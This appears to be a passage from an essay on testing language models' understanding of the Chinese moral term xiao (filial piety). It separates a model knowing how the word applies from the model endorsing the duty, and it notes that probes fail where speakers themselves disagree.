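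A model could also use *xiao* correctly without giving it any weight, just as many people can tell what their religious neighbours would call blasphemous without thinking blasphemy is wrong. A researcher could describe new situations, ask the model which ones Chinese speakers would call *buxiao*, and compare its answers with theirs. The researcher could separately ask the model for advice and check whether it recommends acting on the duty. A model that does well on the first task but ignores the duty in the second has understood the word but judges differently from many of the people who use it.

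A comprehension probe can test whether a model understands *xiao* (filial piety) only in situations where Chinese speakers agree on how the word applies, because the probe needs a correct answer. They may disagree about whether a woman owes *xiao* to her husband's parents as much as to her own, or whether a son owes it to a father who abandoned him. Such a disagreement is about both how to use the word and what family members owe one another, so nobody can supply a correct answer without taking a side in the moral argument.
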